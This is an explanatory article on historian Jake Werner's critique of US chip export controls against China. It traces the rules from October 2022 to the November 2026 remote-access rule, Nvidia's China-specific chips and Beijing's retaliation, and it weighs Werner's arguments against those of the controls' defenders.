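# Jake Werner's views on US semiconductor export controls against China

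## The US chip controls since 2022, and who Jake Werner is

Jake Werner is a historian of modern China and a critic of US export controls on advanced computer chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. The controls Werner objects to began with a US Commerce Department rule of 7 October 2022, which limits China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The department has changed the rule repeatedly since. Werner sees the controls as an attempt to exclude China from a technology, while their supporters see them as a way to protect US security. He argues that they escalate the confrontation between the two countries, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and make cooperation against large-scale harm from AI less likely. He has written about chips mostly in passages of broader work on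 US–China relations.

Werner earned a doctorate in history at the University of Chicago, then taught Chinese history and social theory there. An author's note from those years, Made in China Journal's *Jake Werner*, lists labour, urban space and the global history of capitalism among his interests, and mentions a book manuscript on everyday life in Shanghai from 1925 to 1972. A later profile, Boston University's *Jake Werner*, describes a fellowship from 2020 to 2022 in which he studied how conflict between the United States and China grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. He now directs the East Asia Program at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint and diplomacy. He came to the subject of chips through economic history, and he treats them as one case of a wider conflict over whose economies can grow.

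### Why a few firms can block supply

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but a developer who relies on them needs more chips, more electricity and more time. This is why governments treat compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems, as worth rationing.

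The same hardware has military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, explained its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

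Very few companies can supply this hardware. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also lists Tokyo Electron in Japan, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Synopsys and Cadence, which make chip design software. A buyer turned away by one of these firms often has no other supplier of the same quality. American software and components are used at nearly every stage of production, so the US government can claim authority over goods that never pass through the United States.

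### The rule of October 2022

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted exports company by company, through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive certain US technology without a licence. The bureau came to think this was too narrow. It argued that China deliberately merges civilian and military research, so exporters often cannot tell whether a chip will end up in a weapon, and controls that depend on their knowing will miss many that do. The new rule therefore covered the whole country.

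The rule required a licence to sell China any chip above set performance thresholds, and the bureau said it would presume that most applications should be denied. The rule also added a new category of chipmaking equipment to the control list, and a much wider catch-all under which any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, needs a licence if the exporter knows it will help make advanced chips at a Chinese factory. Advanced chips here are logic chips (processors) of the 14- or 16-nanometre manufacturing generation or newer, and certain memory chips.

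The rule covers people as well as goods. "US persons", a legal term that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the equipment is entirely foreign. Support includes servicing machines, so an American engineer would need a licence to maintain a Dutch tool in a Chinese advanced-chip factory.

The controls covered foreign-made goods through foreign direct product rules. A chip above the thresholds falls under US law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose major equipment derives from them. A US regulation can therefore stop a Taiwanese factory from shipping a Chinese customer's order. The bureau applied a broader version to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

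Official statements of the controls' purpose differ somewhat. The rule's stated aim is to limit China's access to chips for uses "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and its examples are weapons and surveillance. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had put the aim more broadly three weeks earlier, in a speech on technology policy on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced logic and memory chips, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A country can enlarge its lead by holding its rival back, so Sullivan's speech gives Werner's charge of exclusion firmer support than the text of the rule does, though someone who thinks military power follows from computing power will see no conflict between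 the two statements.

### A worked example: the A100 and the A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, added up over all its connections except those to ordinary working memory. It also had to reach a processing power score of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip performs, in trillions per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

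Nvidia's A100 was then a standard chip for AI work. Its data sheet lists rates of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers (Nvidia 2021). Multiplying either rate, in trillions, by the number of bits gives 4,992. (The sheet also lists rates twice as high for a technique that skips zeros in the data, but the rule excludes these.) The A100's main link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The chip therefore met both tests, exceeding the processing threshold by only 4 per cent, which suggests that the bureau set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

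Nvidia responded with the A800. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, a Chinese distributor's specification showed a chip apparently compatible with the A100 except that its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The processing score was still 4,992, but the link was now slower than the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell the chip to China without a licence. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600, but an Nvidia spokesperson said in a statement that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit (Euronews, 2022).

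Link speed was a reasonable measure. Fortune (2023) explained that fast connections make a chip suitable for networking in data centres and supercomputers, and that a slower link leaves processors waiting for each other's results. But a customer could accept the delay or buy more chips, and CSIS counts this among the main oversights of the 2022 rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, replaced the 2022 chip test with one that ignored link speed and used "total processing performance", which for these chips gives the same number as the old score. The A800 scored 4,992, above the limit of 4,800, so it needed a licence. The bureau also added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop suppliers from selling the same computing power in smaller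 pieces. CSIS describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figure applies only to chips that also have a high performance density.

The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, based on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and it extended licence requirements to about 43 more countries from which chips might reach China. That December, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia against redesigning a chip to get around the new limit. If the redesigned chip still enabled AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

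### Allies, memory and the rest of the world

American controls on chipmaking tools would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese firms had filled the orders. In March 2023 both governments announced their own restrictions. The Dutch rules took effect that September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The Netherlands had already kept the next generation, extreme ultraviolet machines, from China. Japan required licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking tool from July.

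On 2 December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its next large set of controls, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Its main new target was high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) made nearly all of this memory. The bureau also added 140 companies to the Entity List and claimed authority over more foreign-made tools, in some cases because they contained a single American chip. By then Beijing had begun responding with its own restrictions on critical minerals.

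On 15 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to regulate the advanced chip market worldwide. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, and it put the weights of the most capable closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) under export control for the first time. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though most of it formally remained in the regulations for another year and a half.

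### The H20 and the H200

When it could no longer sell the A800 in China, Nvidia built another chip for that market, the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, about half the limit. But its fast memory made it good at running models that were already trained. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, which in effect stopped sales. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

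President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has a score of about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and between six and seven times that of the H20. The legal change followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are fairly strict. The buyer must screen its own customers, an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must name remote users in China and seven other places.

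This sequence does not fit Sullivan's formula well. A government would not license the H200 whether it sought the largest possible lead or only China's exclusion. But the reversal applied to finished chips and did not reopen the sale of the tools China could use to make its own.

### The Nvidia affair and the remote-access rule

Until November 2026 the controls had another large gap. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, because the chip never went to China.

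The gap became a public scandal through Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore. It was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). On 12 November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US policymakers are examining whether Alice Huang is an asset of the Chinese government. It also cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These remain allegations. Jensen Huang was back in the post by 23 November, when AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) appeared. He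 faces questions in Congress about the reported affair and about export controls, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

Four days after the resignation, the Commerce Department filed a new rule. The scandal may well have hastened it, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, whose client alert is the fullest account of the text, writes that the industry had generally anticipated some of the changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the purpose is to bring the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments.

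According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across all the chips involved and any data centres that operate as one. That is roughly 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s, a small fraction of what the leading developers use to train a model. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

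The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster lists no change that withdraws the January policy on direct sales. In December 2026, a Chinese company may therefore apply to import H200s under case-by-case review, while a data centre in Singapore needs a licence to buy the same chips and rent them to that company in any quantity.

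## Do the controls escalate confrontation?

In The Nation in November 2022, about six weeks after the first chip rule appeared, Werner described the controls, together with the earlier US campaign against the telecoms company Huawei, as a "limited but extremely provocative form of economic warfare". He thought the root of the trouble was the financial crisis of 2008, not chips. In his account, growth in either country had tended to help the other before the crisis. Afterwards global demand fell, and wages in both countries were too low to make up for it. American and Chinese firms competed for a less promising world market, especially in advanced technology, and leaders on both sides came to see the relationship as zero-sum, meaning that one country could gain only what the other lost. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that month, the Chinese government declared that the world was big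 enough for both countries to prosper, which Werner said was untrue of the world economy as it stood.

In Werner's view, the chip controls make the US–China conflict considerably worse, but repealing them would not end it by itself. *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*, a Quincy Institute policy brief from September 2023, explains why and remains the fullest statement of his case.

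### Competition and exclusion

Werner objects that Biden's officials described every hostile measure they took against China as competition. For him, competition happens in a shared space, such as a sport or a market. It keeps the two sides connected and lets the loser try again. He defines exclusion as an attempt to shut a rival out of a shared space. He grants that this can work against a rival that is weak or no longer wants to take part, but he expects it to destabilise the whole relationship if the rival is strong and wants to stay.

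Werner thinks rules alone are not enough to keep competition healthy. He contrasts Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which compete within limits, with the Sinaloa and Jalisco drug cartels, which do not. In his view, the companies stay within limits because they have a stake in a system that serves them both, which gives each a reason to obey the rules and to believe the other will too. The United States and China once had such a stake in containing the Soviet Union, and later in open world markets. He thinks the stake in open markets has been breaking down since 2008 and that nothing has replaced it.

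Werner classes eight Biden policies as exclusion, including the chip controls, subsidies closed to Chinese firms, and an Asian trade framework that leaves China out. He calls the chip controls "perhaps" the most provocative of the eight, and a "blockade", because they cut off Chinese businesses in general, forbid Americans to help those businesses advance, and do not loosen as technology improves. He says they are meant to freeze China's capacity.

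Nvidia's chips illustrate what he means by freezing. A chip just under the 2022 processing limit scores nearly as high as the A100, released in 2020, but only about 30 per cent as high as the H200, which reached customers in 2024. If the limit stays fixed while the best chips improve, the gap between them and the permitted chips will keep growing. This part of the argument has weakened since January 2026, when the US government began to consider licences for the H200, though the limits on chipmaking tools remain.

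### Why Werner expects a spiral

Werner argues that Chinese leaders cannot ignore the controls because the Communist Party bases its right to rule on having freed China from foreign domination and made the country richer. When foreign powers work together to hold back Chinese technology, they challenge both claims and provoke popular nationalism.

The economic reason is that China's leaders had chosen high technology to replace property as a source of growth. Since the 2008 crisis, the country's growth, government revenue and household savings had all come to depend on a huge real estate bubble, and the leadership had spent a decade looking for a way to deflate it safely. Werner therefore argues that US policy threatened to close China's "escape route from the danger of financial collapse".

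Later events have supported Werner's economic argument less than his political one. In *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, a policy note of May 2026, Werner wrote that Chinese businesses are taking the lead in a growing number of advanced industries, and that the United States risks falling behind in batteries and robotics. China evidently could grow in high technology without free access to the best chips. Chinese leaders may still have feared in 2023 that it could not, and Werner's prediction depends on their fears.

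He also expects restrictions to multiply. He thinks every restriction leaves gaps that lead to further restrictions, just as an empire that expands to protect its frontier acquires a new frontier to protect. China's retaliation then convinces Washington that it faces an unreasonable adversary, which helps to justify the next round.

Much of the later history fits Werner's argument. Nvidia's A800 led to the 2023 rule, and rented computing power abroad led to the November 2026 rule. A week after that rule, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged lawmakers to stop protecting loopholes that China could exploit. But governments amend most regulations when companies find ways around them, and this does not always lead to conflict. The Trump administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, so the process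 does not always lead to more exclusion.

Werner rejects Xi's charge that the United States was pursuing "comprehensive containment, encirclement, and suppression of China". He accepts that Biden's measures were targeted and that Biden did not want to overthrow the Chinese government, but he thinks the aim was to trap China in permanent subordination. He acknowledges that China's retaliation up to September 2023 had been restrained, but he was warning about the direction of the relationship.

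### The defenders' answer

No prominent defender of the controls appears to have answered Werner by name, so their reply must be inferred from their general arguments for the controls.

Defenders of the controls argue first that they are narrow. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department under secretary who formulated them, discussed them in October 2022 with Martijn Rasser at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In Werner's paraphrase, Estevez had no objection to China making the simpler chips that go into airbags, since American carmakers benefit, but China could not have the most advanced ones. Defenders see this as restraint, while Werner cites it as evidence of subordination because Estevez assigns China the low end of the industry. Werner and the defenders agree on what the policy covers but disagree over whether restricting a few products can count as narrow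 when both governments regard those products as the foundation of future growth.

Defenders also say that China moved first. In Lawfare in December 2022, Rasser and Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, defended the controls as a response to China's military build-up and its policy of merging civilian and military technology, which was also the Commerce Department's reason for applying the controls to the whole country. Werner's brief treats national security mainly as a habit of mind that makes officials see threats everywhere. He never weighs what the Chinese military could do with unrestricted access to advanced chips, which is a serious omission. But even if China's actions justify the controls, the controls could still escalate the confrontation.

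Defenders' best evidence that the controls do not escalate confrontation is the diplomacy of 2023. Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing in June. Commerce Secretary Raimondo followed in August and said there was "no room to compromise or negotiate" on national security restrictions. Her department tightened the chip controls in October, but Biden and Xi still met in California on 15 November, two days before the tighter rule took effect, and agreed to restore military communications. Werner (2023) notes in *Common Good Diplomacy*, the companion to his September brief, that Xi had called for peaceful coexistence at Bali despite the first chip restrictions, imposed five weeks earlier.

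Werner had expected the thaw but was unimpressed by it. He argued that the visits softened the rhetoric while officials and politicians in both countries kept building careers and institutions around confrontation. Diplomatic meetings can't settle whether the controls escalate confrontation, since leaders often talk while relations get worse, so China's countermeasures are a better test.

### Chinese retaliation, 2023 to 2025

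In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American memory company. Werner regards this as retaliation for the chip controls. Raimondo called the ban "plain and simple economic coercion". In July, days after the Dutch government published its own restrictions on chipmaking tools, Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, would need licences. Chinese regulators also withheld approval for Intel's purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker. Werner described these measures as restrained and predicted that later ones would be more combative.

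He was right about that. On 3 December 2024, one day after the US controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had previously required licences for these exports. It also warned companies in other countries not to pass the materials on. The timing leaves little doubt that the ban was a response to the US controls.

The crisis of spring 2025 was mostly about tariffs. Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods climbed to 145 per cent in April, and China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many civilian and military products require. Chip rules became part of the dispute later and played a smaller role. In May the Commerce Department stopped sales of chip design software to China during a dispute over rare-earth shipments, and in July it allowed them again as part of a settlement. CSIS's *Export Controls* lists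 bargaining in trade negotiations among the non-security purposes for which Washington has used the controls. Werner's theory doesn't explain this episode well, because officials who want to exclude a rival permanently don't usually offer to restore its access in exchange for metals.

The next crisis centred on export controls. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department issued its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced controls on foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. These controls resembled the US foreign direct product rules, and China singled out advanced chips (14-nanometre or newer) for case-by-case review. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and said he might cancel a planned meeting with Xi.

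Werner described this episode a year later in *Trump and Xi meet on a 'rotting' diplomatic foundation* (2026), an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft. By his account, the Commerce Department provoked a hasty Chinese response, and Trump backed down when he learned what his own administration had done. This is the clearest case of the escalation Werner had predicted. However, the affiliates rule covered listed companies in every industry, so the episode is evidence about US export controls in general more than about chips. China's system also reached across the world and was a much larger step than the US rule it answered, so Beijing shares responsibility for the escalation.

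Taiwan accounts for much of the earlier hostility. In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, Beijing cut off several channels of negotiation after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. China had also used trade to put pressure on other countries well before the rule. In his companion brief, Werner criticises its economic coercion of South Korea, Australia and Lithuania in disputes unrelated to US chip policy. China was already willing to retaliate before the controls, but they gave it repeated occasions to do so, and its measures grew from a partial ban on one company to a claim over goods made anywhere in the world.

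### The truce and its test in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The truce suspended both the affiliates rule and the Chinese rare-earth package for a year, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The meeting also averted the 100 per cent tariff, and the United States agreed to cut its tariff over fentanyl from 20 to 10 per cent, as CFR, a foreign policy think tank, recorded at the time. The core chip controls stayed in place.

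Within six weeks Trump had announced the H200 sales. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* attributes the softer chip policy partly to the leverage China gained from restricting minerals. If that is right, retaliation helped loosen the controls, whereas Werner had expected it to strengthen Washington's belief in exclusion.

The truce is also awkward for Werner's argument. In 2023 he wrote that the two countries could keep intense competition in balance only if they recognised a common good. They have not found one, yet the truce has held for more than a year. In September 2026 he explained this as a "balance of economic terror", in which each side can do the other too much damage for either to risk a fight. He also called the calm a "dangerous illusion" and said pressure was building underneath. He may be right, but his theory is hard to test if both crises and calm count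 as signs of coming conflict. Singleton (2026), an analyst at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described the same stalemate in May as "stability without settlement", and worried that it would lull Washington into neglecting its own vulnerabilities.

Trade diplomacy has meanwhile proceeded separately. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. They set up a Board of Trade, agreed on a framework for US$30 billion of tariff reductions and extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Tariffs remained a separate source of friction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported after the May summit that Washington was preparing to replace tariffs it had lost in court, and that China expected the new ones to stay within the levels set by the truce. The Trump administration also delayed announcing a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan. Because tariffs and Taiwan were both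 causing less friction than usual, the events of November came closer than most to showing the effect of a chip rule alone.

On 9 November China extended its pause on the rare-earth restrictions by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). The Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, and three days later the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Raimondo had used nearly the same phrase about Micron. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

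Two days after these protests, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug, hand-holding and an unusual airport welcome from Xi. The new rule did not wreck the summit. Whether China retaliates may depend on how strictly the US government enforces the rule. Rhodium Group judged in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, that fear of Chinese retaliation would help keep Washington from committing fully to tighter controls.

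The record since 2022 therefore supports Werner's claim in a limited form. China has answered chip controls and related blacklists with economic countermeasures, which grew more severe until both governments moved to ease tensions. There is much less evidence for his larger fear that exclusion will push the two countries towards war, because concern about further damage has so far restrained them both.

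Werner does not appear to have commented publicly on the H20, the H200 or the November rule. His closest remark, in the September article, is that Trump, unlike Biden, does not seek to block China's technological development. Eight weeks later, Trump's administration issued a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, that Rhodium Group call its biggest technology control so far. Werner could fairly take this as support for his older argument that exclusion has a momentum within the government that does not depend on the president. A defender of the rule would reply that officials were closing a large loophole they had found.

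### What Werner would do instead

Werner attributes the zero-sum rivalry to a stagnating world economy, so his alternative is for the two governments to work together to change that economy. In *Common Good Diplomacy* he argues that both are broadly attached to the existing international order and want to reform it. He proposes joint work on climate change, shared financing of development projects in poorer countries, and talks on reforming international institutions in a forum such as the G20, where developing countries have more say. Washington would support Chinese initiatives that ease zero-sum pressures and continue to oppose those that worsen them. He counts China's militarised behaviour around Taiwan and in the South China Sea among the latter.

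In the policy note of May 2026, Werner makes the more concrete recommendation that the United States admit Chinese investment in advanced industries on condition that the investors transfer technology, create good jobs and build up local supply chains. He bases this on a proposed European law under which a Chinese investment above €100 million would have to meet four of six such requirements. He also points to the 1980s, when Washington responded to Japanese competition partly by encouraging Japanese carmakers to build factories in America. Oren Cass, of the think tank American Compass, objects that subsidised Chinese firms could take over the US market and then withdraw, leaving American industry to collapse. Werner calls this catastrophising, and relies on the conditions and close monitoring to prevent such an outcome.

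Werner does not want trade with China restored on just any terms. In *An Alternative View of What's Next After the Trump-Xi Summit*, Werner (2026) criticised a peace built on the interests of wealthy executives, and named Jensen Huang among the businessmen who travelled to Beijing with Trump. He opposes the restriction that the H200 sales relax, but that does not mean he welcomes the sales.

The May article does not say what should happen to the chip controls, and the investment note never mentions chips or export controls. The note does endorse "prudent national security safeguards", which could include a limit on the most powerful chips. *Common Good Diplomacy* proposes new global guidelines for economic statecraft, which could cover export controls, but Werner does not say so. His general argument points towards loosening the controls through negotiation, but it does not show which chips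 or tools he would allow China to buy, or what he would ask for in return.

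## Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Werner's second objection to excluding China is that exclusion gives it a reason to stop depending on the United States. Applied to chips, this would mean that the controls speed up China's self-reliance, or its ability to design and make chips and chipmaking tools without foreign suppliers. Other critics have made this argument about chips more directly than he has.

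### What Werner says about chips and what he says in general

In his September 2023 brief for the Quincy Institute, Werner wrote that Xi's government was reducing its dependence on the United States and its allies and preparing to resist their pressure and, if necessary, win a war. He thought Washington was betting that it could subordinate China permanently and that China's leaders would then give in. If either bet failed, the United States would face "a bitter enemy with no stabilizing investment in the U.S. system". The chip controls were among the policies he had in mind, but in this passage he discussed those policies as a group and made no prediction about Chinese chipmaking.

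In *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, Werner (2024) writes that China had long wanted to make key products itself, for the profits and the well-paid jobs, but had pursued that aim through world markets. In his account, the US and Chinese economies began to separate in earnest with Trump's tariffs and his attempt to destroy Huawei. Biden then added more restrictions, and both governments now want to be largely self-sufficient in several industries, including advanced computing, though Werner mentions chips only as an example. Because he dates the turn to Trump's first term, his account implies that the controls of October 2022 could only have sped up a change that was already under way.

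In his May 2026 policy note, Werner argued that exclusion deprives American companies of Chinese revenue that would have paid for research, of competitive pressure from some of the world's most innovative firms, and of the know-how that comes from working with them. He also warned that a more advanced China would have less reason to accept terms that favour America, so Washington should bargain soon. His examples were electric cars, batteries and robots.

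The point about revenue has not held for Nvidia so far. Its annual revenue rose from about $27 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. The point may apply better to makers of chipmaking tools, for whom China is a very large market. The worry about know-how applies more readily to chips, since Chinese developers who cannot count on Nvidia have a reason to write software for Huawei's processors instead.

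The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, has argued for years that chip controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Its *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) included this claim. After the Nvidia scandal, Castro (2026), writing for ITIF in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, argued that sweeping new limits would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has an obvious commercial interest, argues much the same.

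### A drive that began before 2022

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have built a chip industry anyway. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) writes that China's strategy of replacing foreign technology "long predates" US limits on AI chips.

He is right about the dates. In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. A year later it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that gave priority to semiconductors and other industries and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. That target is awkward for Werner, because a government that plans to replace most imported parts wants more than a better place in world markets, even if it buys foreign machines to do so.

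The government added a second chip fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019, a few months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Each was larger than the last, and the bigger increase came after the October 2022 controls. The controls appear to have accelerated a long-standing programme, but only the first fund shows what Beijing would spend without this kind of American pressure.

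The controls probably made more difference to Chinese companies than to the Chinese state. Before them, a chip factory in Shanghai had little reason to buy a second-rate Chinese machine when it could buy the best from California or the Netherlands. Once Washington could cut off that supply, buying the Chinese machine became a form of insurance. Its maker gained paying customers who reported its faults, which subsidies alone had not reliably provided. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* similarly concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive for self-reliance, though they also disrupted China's access to the most advanced chips and tools.

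Huawei is the critics' best example. Werner notes that US restrictions on its purchases of chips and software cut its smartphone sales by 80 per cent between 2020 and 2021. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The 2022 rule was meant to keep that generation of chips out of China's reach. Raimondo called the news of Chinese progress "incredibly disturbing". CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* treats Huawei's recovery as proof that controls will not impede Chinese innovation over the longer term. The research firm TechInsights found that SMIC has since moved on to a 5-nanometre chip, according to RealClearMarkets' *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026).

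However, SMIC made the 2023 chip on older imported machines. The chip showed that China could get more out of foreign tools than Washington expected, but it did not show that China could make chips without them.

### The defenders' measure is time

Few serious defenders claim that the controls can stop China. The Center for a New American Security's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls the policy a "speed bump" that was never meant as a wall. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst and one of the best-known advocates of the controls, writes in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that success requires Washington to prevent large-scale smuggling and to keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He expects both to be exceedingly difficult, and thinks controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

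On this view, the important measure is how much less compute China has, and for how long. Allen (2025) told the Senate that without Biden's controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. That guess can't be tested, but it is reasonable because China builds power stations quickly and its technology companies had the money and the desire to buy the chips.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the controls, makes a related point about the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that, like the A800, was made for China with a slower link between chips. The training took 2,788,000 chip-hours, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*. That is about 58 days on 2,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $5.6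 million, excluding earlier experiments.

Critics took this as evidence that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress in AI. But China could legally import H800s until the 2023 rule restricted them. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* therefore dates the controls' full effect from October 2023, and describes their purpose as limiting China's total training compute rather than any one project. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also blames smuggling, stockpiling and weak oversight of manufacturers such as TSMC.

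The defenders have the stronger argument here. DeepSeek's methods also work for a company with fifty times as many chips, and a model trained on Nvidia hardware does not demonstrate self-reliance in chips. The episode does show that a shortage of compute limits capability less than some supporters of the 2022 rule had hoped.

### Two readings of the H20 episode

Washington in effect ran a small experiment when it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in the summer of 2025. IFP's *The H20 Problem* counted pending Chinese orders for more than 1.3 million of the chips, worth over $16 billion, from buyers including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But in September the Chinese government decided to ban its firms from buying Nvidia products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025).

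ITIF infers that Chinese leaders would rather have their companies use domestic chips, even inferior ones, and that the American ban had been enforcing that preference at Nvidia's expense.

Defenders of the controls can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If Beijing reserves the market for Huawei even when Washington permits sales, lifting the controls will not end the push for self-reliance. Phillips-Robins saw the same pattern in December 2025, after Trump's decision on the H200. The Chinese government had signalled that customers must keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. China's Ministry of State Security was reportedly considering asking buyers to explain why Huawei could not meet their needs.

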